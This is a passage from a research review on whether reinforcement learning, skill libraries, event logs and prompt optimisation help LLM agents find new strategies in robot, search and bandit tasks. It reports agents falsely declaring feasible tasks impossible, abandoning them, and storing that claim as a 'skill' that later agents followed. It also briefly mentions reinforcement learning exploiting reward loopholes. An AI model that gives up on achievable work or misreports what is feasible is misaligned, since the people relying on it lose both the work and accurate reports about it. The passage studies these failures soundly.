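The grammar model found its shortcuts by ordinary sampling, without broader exploration, and GRPO differed from RFT by selecting better among the model's attempts. But the researchers had provided easier problems on which a shortcut could first earn a reward, much as Craftax rewards a player for gathering wood long before the final boss. In the *Manufactoria* puzzles, where no attempt succeeded, training started working only after researchers added partial credit or practice on closely related puzzles. An agent asked to repair an unfamiliar program may have neither, because the tests often reward only a complete repair and nobody knows which simpler repairs would help it learn the missing idea.

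## What scaffolding and skill libraries achieve without retraining

When all an agent's attempts fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The failed attempts may still contain useful evidence, such as an error message or a picture of a robot hand closing beside a handle. A scaffold can show the model this evidence, prompt it to try again, and save whatever works as text or code, all without changing the weights. This often helps a model use strategies it can already carry out, and with good enough feedback it has also led to the discovery of some new ones.

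### How a skill library works

Voyager, which played Minecraft in 2023, is an early example of an agent with a skill library. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as organising experience into executable skills, and *Skeptic* (Sun and colleagues) notes that it checked whether a task was complete before storing a skill. A program that had made a pickaxe could then help with any later task that needed one.

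Most skills are now folders of text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million of them, including some duplicates across collections. Each folder contains an instruction file that opens with a name and a one-line description, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long. The agent uses the description to decide whether a skill is relevant, and the scaffold then makes the rest available.

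An agent can also write its own entries. In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold in which a language model writes Python programs to control a robot. The scaffold records what each command in the program did, so that the model can work out why a run failed. In one simulated household task, the robot found a radio on a table but could not drive up to it. The record showed that the route planner had rejected every destination within about 20 cm of the table, because these fell inside a safety margin. The agent rewrote the program to approach from other sides, and the robot picked up the radio. The library entry contained the general lesson:

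| Part of the entry | Content in the radio example |
|---|---|
| Sign of the failure | The planner returns repeated errors near an obstacle |
| When to apply the skill | The chosen destinations fall inside the safety margin |
| Repair | Try other directions around the object, then look for it again and grasp it |
| Code, where useful | A short sketch of the new approach routine |

A second agent that has not seen the first one's work tries the proposed skill on the original task. If it also succeeds, a coordinating agent adds the skill to the library. Agents working on later tasks read the library before they write their programs.

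Such entries can help with tasks that were never attempted while the library was being built. Lu and colleagues built a library from 90 short tasks and tried it on longer ones without further debugging. The agent succeeded in 31% of episodes, compared with 4% for an earlier system, and its success rate rose with the size of the library. Three skills from simulation also helped the agent program a real robot of a different design. With the relevant skill, the agent wrote a program for opening and pushing a drawer that worked in 11 of 20 trials. Without the skill, it used four times as many tokens and never produced a working program.

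As a library grows, finding the right entry becomes harder. Ma and colleagues first retrieve skills whose descriptions resemble the task, then have a language model remove those that clearly don't apply. They also revise old entries, for example when an attempt meets all of a skill's stated criteria and still fails, since the criteria may be too loose. They trained the model by reinforcement learning at the same time, so their results do not show what the library would achieve alone. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents did substantially worse when they had to choose which skills to load, and worse still when the right skills were mixed with distractors from a collection of 34,000.

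### Strategies a model could execute but did not find

*Skeptic* gives an unusually clear separation between executing a strategy and discovering one. Sun and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, in the ASPIRE scaffold. On seven simulated tasks, which included opening drawers, turning on a stove and pushing a plate, the model's programs failed in all 50 test layouts of each task. The researchers then changed the library that the model could read:

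| Library | Successes in 350 episodes | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0 | 0 of 7 |
| The model's own, after the researchers rewrote or removed every claim that a task was impossible and required three distinct strategies before it could give up | 9 | 1 of 7 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 on the same seven tasks | 342 | 7 of 7 |

Qwen succeeded in at least 90% of episodes on every task when given the skill library from Opus 5.5, a much stronger model. Just asking the agents for different strategies helped little, because they kept trying small variations of their first approach and didn't change their explanation of why it had failed.

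The score of 342 is somewhat generous because the supplied library included code written for these same tasks, so Qwen may have copied part of the execution as well as the plan. Sun and colleagues therefore call the score an upper bound on the benefit of a better library.

### False claims of impossibility

The model often stopped looking for a solution because it had misread a failure. In one drawer task, the gripper closed on empty air, but the close command still reported completion. When the drawer did not move, the agent concluded that a mechanical stop was blocking it. The coordinator then gave up on a second task with the same drawer for the same reason, although both tasks were possible. In another case, the agent was asked to move a plate, but it decided that a bowl 10.8 cm wide was too big for its gripper, which opens 8.2 cm.

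Sun and colleagues read the reports from every attempt that ended with a success rate below 80%. In each run, the agent claimed that a necessary step was impossible on an average of 21 of the 60 tasks. On an average of 19.5 of those, the claim was false, because some model or version of the scaffold reached 80% success.

The library could pass such a mistake to later tasks. In one run, a program for putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket failed in all 15 practice layouts. The agent proposed a "skill" stating that a narrow, top-heavy bottle could not go there. A second agent followed this advice, failed as well, and approved the entry. The agent on the next task cited the entry and failed in all 50 test layouts. Yet in another run with the same scaffold, the same model put the salad dressing in the basket 88% of the time. Two agents built on one model are likely to make the same mistake,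 so the second agent's failure is only weak evidence that the task is impossible.

### Discovery with better feedback

Sun and colleagues made two changes without changing the model's weights. First, they added a program that compiles an event log from the robot's sensors after each failed practice run. For every movement, the log records whether the hand reached its target and, if not, how far short it stopped. For every grasp, it records how far the jaws closed and whether the depth camera detected a surface between them. Each line is labeled as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference, so the agent can tell measurements from interpretations.

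In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the jaws closed to 4 mm, the camera detected nothing between them, and the nearest surface was 2.6 cm further ahead. The log listed "empty close" as an inference from these readings. This gives an agent reason to move the gripper forward before concluding that the bowl is the problem. The log also records where each object ended up. If the agent has to put two objects in a basket and only one has moved, it can leave the half of its program that worked unchanged.

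The second change was a stricter rule for adding skills. The program behind a proposed skill must now succeed in at least 8 of 15 practice layouts, and a second agent must still reproduce the result. The scaffold counts successes from its own records, so the agent's opinion of its program does not matter. This rule would have kept out the false claim about the bottle, which came from a program with no successes.

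Across 80 tasks, success in the test layouts rose from 63.4% to 78.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.4 to 21.6 points for the gain. The model, starting library and number of program revisions were the same in both versions. On the first 60 tasks, Sun and colleagues also tested each change separately. After going through all the tasks, the agent could return to those below 80% with the complete library, so the table gives success rates before and after these reruns:

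| Version of the scaffold | After the first attempt at each task | After reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3% | 70.1% |
| Stricter rule for adding skills | 54.0% | 81.3% |
| Event log | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Both | 80.2% | 86.9% |

The event log helped from the first attempt, as one would expect if it helps the agent understand its failures. The stricter rule helped only in the reruns. Small differences in this table mean little, because two complete runs of the original scaffold ended at 63.6% and 76.6%.

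The best evidence of discovery comes from the seven tasks on which the model had scored zero. On four of them, the model scored zero again in two further runs with the original scaffold, but averaged between 49% and 95% with the improved one. It had already succeeded nine times on one of the four with the cleaned-up library, but on the other three it had succeeded only with the library from Opus 5.5. By the standard used here, those strategies were discoveries relative to the earlier runs without that library. Sun and colleagues started every run with a library released by the ASPIRE project, so some of the ideas may have come from there. However, runs with the original scaffold had the same library and did not turn it into working programs.

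On a fifth task, opening the middle drawer, the improved scaffold averaged 50%, but the original one averaged 45% in its two later runs, so the model could sometimes find this strategy without help. Such variation was common. Eleven of the 60 tasks still averaged below 80% with both changes, but on nine of these at least one of the four runs (two per scaffold) reached 86% or more.

The last two tasks were pushing a plate to the front of the stove and opening the bottom drawer. Qwen never wrote a working program for either task in any practice layout, with or without the event log. With the library from Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 90% and 100% of episodes, respectively. Better evidence about failures was evidently not enough for Qwen to find the missing strategy.

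An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion when the log omits the relevant measurement. In a task to turn off a stove, the log showed that the robot was holding the knob and that the stove had not moved, but not the angle of the knob. The agent's program had worked in 12 of 15 practice layouts, but in one run the agent concluded from the three failures that it could not complete the turn, and the coordinator closed the task. Average success on this task fell from 99% to 49%. On the separate Robosuite benchmark, the two changes raised average success over seven tasks from 35.3% to 47.0%, but the model still declared one task, nut assembly, physically infeasible.

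ASPIRE provides further evidence that feedback matters. With Claude Opus 4.6, its success rate on the three shorter groups of tasks was 14% without the detailed record of each command and 62% with it. The component that provides this record also lets the agent test its repairs, so the gain does not come from the extra information alone.

### Stronger models in the same scaffold

Lu and colleagues also ran several commercial models in ASPIRE. On the 80 tasks that Sun and colleagues used, the results were as follows:

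| Model | Scaffold | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ASPIRE | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ASPIRE | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ASPIRE with the two changes from *Skeptic* | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ASPIRE | 92.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ASPIRE | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ASPIRE | 98.6% |

The stronger models sometimes chose a different plan. One task was to put a book under a shelf, but the gap was too low for a robot hand holding the book upright. A human operator tilted the book and slid it in. Opus 4.6 lifted it above the cabinet, got stuck and never succeeded. Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of test layouts. GPT-6 Astra laid it flat, dropped it and pushed it, which worked in 22%. In another task, two objects blocked a plate that the robot had to move to a stove. Opus 5.5 pushed them out of the way, while Astra lifted the plate over them.

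This comparison cannot show that these plans came from the reinforcement learning that companies use to train such models. The models probably differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, and nobody outside the companies can run the version of Opus 5.5 from before reinforcement learning. The scaffolds differed too, since the Claude models ran in Anthropic's command-line program and the GPT models in OpenAI's. Qwen also started with the library that ASPIRE had released, which may explain how a 27-billion-parameter model outscored Opus 4.6.

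The case studies also don't show whether the stronger models discovered their plans. A model that on its first attempt proposes knocking the book over already had that strategy available.

### Skills written by people and by models

People can often supply what a model lacks by writing skills for it. Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software engineering, with and without skills written by people. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. By field, the gain ranged from 10 points in mathematics to 29 in natural science.

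Two tasks show why such gains are hard to interpret. In one, agents had to identify monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with a skill that named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which US government hydrologists use for this purpose, and explained how to calculate it. The method appears in textbooks, so the models may well have learned it in training and the skill only prompted them to use it. In the other task, which involved investment funds' regulatory filings, success rose from zero to 68.5%. That skill explained how to find the filings and how their tables work, which is closer to supplying missing knowledge.

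Skills also lowered average success on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by at most 7.4 points. In some cases the skill replaced a simpler, better strategy that the agent would have used by itself. The five tasks with the longest skills gained less than a point on average, while tasks with short or medium-length skills gained around 20.

Li and colleagues then asked three agents to write their own skills. In one session, the agent was told to read the task and write a skill for it without solving the task. In a second session, a fresh copy of the agent attempted the task with that skill.

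| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The poor results for self-written skills reflect several problems that the experiment does not separate. Li and colleagues examined 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skill. The skill's content therefore cannot explain why these agents did worse than agents without skills. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the task needed. One self-written skill did contain a serious error. It stated as fact that a scan's coordinates were in millimetres, which made the resulting mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even this case is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers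 later changed the test to accept that reading of the data as well.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026) cites the benchmark's first release, in which the average loss was only 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that tasks and instructions have changed between versions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. In both releases, models gained nothing from advice they had written without trying the task. This fits Chen's conclusion that expert skills are valuable largely because they supply what models leave out, but it does not show what a model could learn by practising.

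### Trying different strategies on purpose

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, let an agent practise before it finalises a skill. Because a higher temperature often leaves the overall plan alone, they vary the plan directly:

1. An agent writes four different strategies for a practice version of the task. They might differ in which algorithm or software library to use, or in how to interpret the instructions.
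2. Four fresh agents each try one of the strategies.
3. The first agent compares the successful and failed attempts and writes a skill from the differences.
4. A separate agent checks the skill for details copied from the practice task, such as filenames, that would not apply elsewhere.
5. Four more agents use the skill with new strategies aimed at its weaknesses, and the first agent revises it.

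On 83 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 30% of attempts without a skill, 44% with a human-written skill, 48% with a skill from one round of practice and 57% with a skill from two rounds. Learning from attempts therefore worked better than writing advice in advance. On 23 tasks where the agent had always failed, both without a skill and with the human-written one, skills learned from practice raised average success to 40%.

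The agents may have discovered new strategies on those 23 tasks, but they did not have to find everything themselves. If the practice attempts left a question open, the agent could read the practice task's tests and then, if necessary, its reference solution. The final test used different data, so copying an answer would not have worked, but a general method could easily carry over. A rival procedure that could also read the practice solutions reached 25% on the same tasks, so this access may explain much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also did not test four ordinary attempts without assigned strategies, so they did not measure the effect of deliberately varying the strategies.

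An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from practising on a single task. One agent practised on a medical form and learned to leave a box empty if the case description did not mention it. The test used a court form on which such boxes needed an explicit "no". The agent had completed this form in all four attempts without a skill but failed all five with one.

ASPIRE includes another way to vary strategies. When ordinary debugging has stalled, the model proposes several different programs, runs them, and bases the next set on the three best programs so far and the problems that remain. With Opus 4.6, this raised average success on the shorter tasks from 62% to 72%. With Opus 5, it raised success at putting a mug in a microwave from zero to 42%. The search gave the model more attempts as well as more variety, so either could have produced the improvement. (Researchers have applied evolutionary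 search to open problems in mathematics and computer science too.)

### How agents explore when nobody tells them how

Agents may need such procedures because they seldom explore systematically by themselves. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei et al., 2026) gave seven models a hidden formula to work out. The agent could set three to five variables and see the result. If the formula is $A + B \times C$, changing only $A$ from 2 to 3 raises the result by exactly 1, whatever $B$ and $C$ are. If the agent changes all three at once, it cannot tell which variable caused the difference.

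A step counted as strategic if it changed only one variable. Without instructions or examples showing this approach, about 22% of the classified exploration steps were strategic. The share rose to 92% when the prompt told the agent to vary one thing at a time and guided it through rounds of observation and hypothesis. This is the simplest form of elicitation, since the models could follow the strategy as soon as the prompt described it.

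Even when guided to follow the strategy, the models still failed on most of the problems. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the seven with guidance, got 12.6% of formulas right without it and 24.7% with it, with no worked examples in either case. The guidance also included feedback on whether each hypothesis was correct, which might alone have helped. For the Llama model, that feedback alone raised the score only to 13.2%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the guidance. For GPT-4o, it raised the score from 16.1% to 19.5%, the same as the full guidance.

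In many attempts, the models also stuck too closely to an early guess. Without guidance, Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44% of the attempts that contained more than one hypothesis, much as the robot agent kept its explanation for a stuck drawer. All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may explore better. The study is most useful for separating two easily confused problems, collecting informative evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it.

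### Improving prompts instead of weights

*Prompt optimisation* automates the search for better instructions. One method, *GEPA* (2025), runs a system on some tasks and has a language model read the full attempts, including the reasoning and tool outputs. The model identifies what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. GEPA then tests the prompt and combines lessons from prompts that have done well.

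By reading the logs, GEPA can use information that GRPO ignores. Suppose the coding agent from the invoice example fails eight times, and each time its log shows that the server's clock was still set to London. GRPO gets eight equal rewards, so it makes no change. A model that reads the logs could add "Set the clock as well as the customer's time zone" to the prompt after a single failure. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which summarises the GEPA results, GEPA beat GRPO by up to 20 percentage points on six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than the 24,000 used in the GRPO runs.

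Later work has improved on GEPA but also made the comparison with reinforcement learning less one-sided. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a method in which an agent manages the whole search, keeps notes and returns to earlier prompts when a change fails. It beat GEPA on every task tested, with the same number of calls to the model whose prompt it was improving, and a full run cost less than $20. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler form of prompt search was competitive overall, though GRPO did better on some tasks. It also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes in a reward.

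*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes how quickly a method finds good behaviour from which behaviour it can reach at all. GEPA's small number of rollouts is evidence of speed. That speed may come from richer feedback, since GRPO learned only from scores. A fair test would give both methods the same information, but standard GRPO cannot use a written explanation of a failure.

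The choice of model to write the prompts also matters. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write them for both methods. If the model that writes the prompts knows more than the model that follows them, the search may pass on a strategy rather than discover one, as the library from Opus 5.5 did for Qwen. To show convincingly that prompt optimisation can discover strategies, an experiment would use one model in both roles, on tasks that model had failed in many attempts with the best prompt available beforehand.

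## What training adds when agents use tools and act in environments

Most tests of whether reinforcement learning adds new strategies use problems that a model answers in one response. Agent tasks may be different, because one action can reveal what the next one should be. Suppose an agent with a search tool has to find the nationality of a film's director. It must search for the film to learn the director's name, then search for the director. If it can search only once per attempt, it learns the name but can't look the director up. More attempts don't help unless the model already knows or guesses the name, because each attempt starts without the results of earlier ones.

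In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and colleagues therefore limit both the number of attempts and the rounds of interaction, such as searches, in each attempt. Their measure, *Pass@(k,T)*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each may use at most $T$ rounds. They estimate it with the same formula as pass@k, applied to attempts limited to $T$ rounds. If $T$ is 0, the agent cannot use its tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

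### Two-step search questions

Zhai and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on two paragraphs. Half were two-step questions like the one about the film. The other half were comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. For these, the agent can work out both searches from the question alone. For each question, the search tool covered ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and returned the paragraph that best matched the query. The agent could search up to five times and earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

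They also trained a copy of the model to imitate expert examples for the same 200 questions. They built these examples from the benchmark's notes on where each answer can be found. Then they gave every model 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of both kinds. As a control, they added 100 mathematics problems to be solved without a tool, a subject that neither kind of training had covered.

| Type of task | Solved by base model | Solved after imitation | Solved after reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
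|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-step questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 9 two-step questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, and the reverse was true of only 1.

The curves also crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. With one attempt at a two-step question, the base model scored 36.3% and the trained agent 33.5%. The trained agent overtook the base model at about four attempts and led by 4 percentage points at 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do but made it slightly less reliable.

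### Whether five more questions are an expansion

A gain of five questions and a loss of one could easily be luck. If training had no effect on which questions a model can solve, each of the six that changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (exact sign test, p ≈ 0.22, author's own calculation). Pooling the two-step and comparison questions gives 10 gains and 2 losses, with a p-value of about 0.04, which is more suggestive.

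Other results from the same experiment suggest how noisy the scores are. Imitation training on search questions raised the mathematics score by five problems, which is more than the net gain of four two-step questions that supports the claim of expansion. The reinforcement-learning agent solved 78 two-step questions 150 steps before the end of training, one more than the base model.

Sampling the base model again on the five questions gained in training would help show whether it could already solve them, since a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

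The 9-to-1 result is less likely to be luck, with a p-value of about 0.02 (author's own calculation), but much of it comes from the imitation-trained agent failing on questions the base model had solved. That agent lost seven two-step questions this way and gained only three. It also searched in less varied ways, averaging 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both agents saw the same questions. But imitation training took 12 minutes on one fixed example per question, while reinforcement learning took 55 hours and about 16,000 attempts, so the amount of practice may matter as much as the learning signal.

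The questions also depend less on a second search than their name suggests:

| Searches allowed on two-step questions | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 64 attempts | Trained agent, 1 attempt | Trained agent, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 3% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 67% | 27.2% | 71% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 76% | 32.7% | 80% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 77% | 33.5% | 81% |

The base model solved 67 of the 100 questions with a single search. Because there are only ten paragraphs to choose from, a query based on the question may find the second paragraph directly, or the model may know the rest. Only about ten questions seem to need another search. Both models level off after two searches, so training did not teach the agent to follow longer chains.

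On comparison questions, allowing more searches hurt the base model. Its first-attempt success rate fell from 31.6% with a limit of two searches to 18.6% with a limit of five, while the trained agent's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. Training appears to have helped a great deal when the limit is five, but the base model does at least as well when the limit is two.

### Old strategies carried out better

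Zhai and colleagues explain the gains more modestly than their headline suggests. They think that training shifted probability toward the model's existing strategies that more often end in a correct answer, without adding many new ones. The trained agent's search queries were fairly predictable under the base model, with a perplexity of 2.07, while its reasoning about the results was less so, at 3.08.

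They also read the attempts at the five gained questions. In each case, the base model's first search found the right paragraph, but the model then reworded the question, wrote too narrow a query or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name from the paragraph into its second search. The base model was already trying to follow the two-step strategy, so the gain looks like better execution, even if the base model really could not have answered the five questions.

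Another version of the agent received a small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It gained correct answers on four two-step questions and lost them on three. This is weak evidence on whether such bonuses help, because a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000. Its score of 78 matches the ordinary run's score at step 850.

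### Recovering from mistakes

Longer tasks provide stronger evidence that training agents differs from training on single answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied pass@(k,T) to four benchmarks: programming over several rounds, calling software functions, querying databases, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Agents trained by GRPO stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. But with the number of attempts fixed at eight and fewer rounds allowed in each, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

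To find out why, they put both models in identical situations partway through a task and sampled 16 next actions from each. In two of the benchmarks, a program scored these actions. For FrozenLake, it calculated how good each move would be if the agent played perfectly afterward, and for programming, it counted how many tests the code passed.

| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model's next action was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
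| The same, just after a deliberately inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's success when continuing after the mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after the mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes, but it did not generally choose better actions. That recovery skill explains why it needs enough rounds to show an advantage. The programming score may also undervalue some useful actions. For example, an agent that runs a rough draft to see the error message passes few tests in that round but learns something for the next one.

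On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhu and colleagues measured how probable the trained agent's actions were under the base model. The average negative log-probability was 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions, so a typical action by the trained agent was about seven times less likely. Over 20 steps, a factor of seven per step compounds to about $10^{17}$. The base model could plausibly take any one of these actions but would almost never produce the whole sequence. Similarly, the coding agent had every skill needed to reproduce the invoice bug but never used them together.

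The calculation concerns exact wording, though, and an agent can carry out the same plan with many different sequences of commands. So a sequence that the base model would almost never write may still follow a plan it often uses.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to decide when to gather information and when to use what it has. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) isolated this decision with a *bandit* problem. The agent has 50 presses to earn as much as it can from a row of buttons. Each button has a different average payoff, which the agent can learn only by pressing it. If the agent settles too early on a button that pays fairly well, it may never find the best one.

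A standard solution called UCB, for upper confidence bound, gives each button $a$ a score and presses the one with the highest. In its usual form, the score is

$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the button's average payoff so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.6 over ten presses scores 1.37. One with an average of 0.4 over two presses scores 2.13, so the agent presses that one next. Under UCB, the agent presses untried buttons before any others.

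Language models explored much less than this. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 tried about 65% of them and the 2-billion-parameter version 40%. The models tried few new buttons after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But it calculated correctly and pressed that button in only about 21% of all decisions. In another 58%, it calculated correctly but pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. The researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*. Since the prompt had supplied the strategy, the model failed at carrying it out, which shows that a model may be unable to follow a strategy reliably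 even when it can explain it and do the arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on many bandit problems and tested them on new ones. Both earned more reward after training, and the smallest tried 12% more of the buttons, although its exploration declined at first and recovered only later in training. Giving it an extra reward for pressing each untried button raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70% and brought its total reward closer to UCB's. Making the agent press every button once at the start also helped a lot, which suggests that the models could use the information well once they had it.

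Imitation worked better here than it did on the search questions. A model trained on 32,000 examples of UCB did about as well as UCB itself. When people know a good way to explore and can provide many examples of it, an agent doesn't need to discover it. The experiment is limited because its models were old and fairly small, and because every option in a bandit problem is visible from the start, whereas a coding agent has no list of the strategies it hasn't tried.

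### Robots that have the plan but not the movements

In robot tasks, researchers can separately check whether an agent has a sensible plan and whether it can carry it out. Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model that controlled two robot arms. A separate vision program supplied the objects' locations, and the model chose each hand's position and angle and when to open or close it.

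Before training, the model succeeded in 8.3% of scenes on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. Its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. The controller rejected 32% as physically impossible, and most of the other incorrect ones missed the object or served no purpose, such as moving an empty gripper across the table.

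Pikus and colleagues trained the model on 40 simple tasks in simulation, such as picking up, stacking and turning objects, none of which came from the benchmark. Afterward, 85% of its movement commands were correct and it succeeded in 74.0% of scenes, about the same as GPT-6 Astra in the same scaffold (72.2%). On a real robot, successes rose from 5 to 29 out of 30 trials. Training hardly changed the model's plans, which had the same objects, destination and order as before in more than 90% of scenes.

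This is a large gain in execution with almost no change in strategy as Pikus and colleagues measured it. But their definition of a plan is coarse. They count the choice between grasping a box from above or from the side as movement, though it could equally count as part of the strategy. In *Skeptic*, where a similar model wrote programs to control a robot, seven tasks failed in every episode because strategies at this level of detail were missing.

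Some of the 40 training tasks never produced a success, even after a first round of GRPO. For these, the researchers searched from partial attempts:

1. Save the state of the attempt after every completed movement.
2. Choose a saved state, preferring those that show progress, have led to successes or have had few tries.
3. Reset the simulator, repeat the stored actions to get back to that state, and let the model continue from there in a new way.
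4. Stop using states from which the model keeps failing.

If a model completes each stage of a three-stage task one time in ten, it needs about 1,000 attempts from the beginning for one success. If it can resume from the end of each completed stage, it needs about 30 attempts at individual stages. The search found solutions to several tasks that ordinary sampling had never solved, and the researchers added these solutions to the model's training examples. This search requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a way to recognise progress, which many real tasks lack. Pikus and colleagues also rewarded partial progress, giving up to 0.9 points for approaching, grasping, lifting and moving an object, and 5 points for completing the task.

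The trained model could also do things it had never practised. In one episode, it picked up a test tube lying on its side, turned it upright and lowered it into a rack. In another, it passed the tube from one hand to the other in mid-air, but the prompt had described how to do this. The first is the better candidate for a new strategy, because the model received only the goal. Each example is a single filmed episode, so we can't tell from them how often the model succeeds.

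### Easier tasks as a way to harder ones

Training does not always require partial rewards or saved states. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B only camera images and the robot arm's position, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. One group, LIBERO-Long, contains longer tasks.

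The base model succeeded in about 2% of episodes on the three easier sets of tasks and 0.4% on LIBERO-Long. With eight attempts per group, GRPO has a success to learn from in about one group in seven at a 2% success rate, and about one in 32 at 0.4%. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the easier tasks first, and its success rate in training rose to about 70% within 148 steps. By then, it also succeeded in 39.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Long, without having trained on it. Once the model was succeeding on the LIBERO-Long tasks, the researchers added them to the training, and its success rate on them rose to 53.2%. Over the whole benchmark, success rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort.

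The 0.4% on LIBERO-Long corresponds to 2 successes in 500 episodes, with 50 episodes for each of ten tasks, so the base model never completed at least eight of them. After training on the other groups, the model succeeded 195 times, which requires successes on at least four tasks. It therefore completed at least two tasks that the base model had failed in all 50 attempts. This is a clear case of training on some tasks enabling a model to complete others, which the theory of what a model can sample allows. The paper does not separate planning failures from movement failures, but the results of Pikus and colleagues suggest that much of the gain is in movement.

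After further training on two tasks in another simulator, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never encountered, while the base model succeeded in none. Transfer to very different tasks was weaker. On the full RoboDojo benchmark, successes rose from 1 to 21 of 540 episodes, and 15 of these came from the two tasks used in training. Many failures occurred because the model ran out of room in its context, which ended 370 episodes.

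Tang and colleagues also used published results to compare their model with $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot model trained on demonstrations of every LIBERO task. $\pi_{0.5}$ did better on the original tasks, with a 96.9% success rate. When testers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different task, its success rate fell to 0.75%, because it tended to carry out the task it had learned there. Tang and colleagues' model, trained by reinforcement learning, reached 57.4% on these changed tasks. The two models differ in much besides training method, including size and general knowledge, so imitation may not be the only reason for the gap. Pikus and colleagues got most of their gain, from 8.3% to 58.3%, by having the model imitate its own successes.

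### Environments that have to be learned by experiment

In these robot tasks, the models at least knew roughly what to do. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) consider environments whose rules or successful strategies may be absent from a model's training data, so the agent must find them by experiment. They built Interphyre, a set of physics puzzles in which the player places a single ball and a simulator shows the result. In the catapult puzzle, the ball must land on one arm of a lever and fling a second ball to a target. The positions of the lever and target vary between versions.

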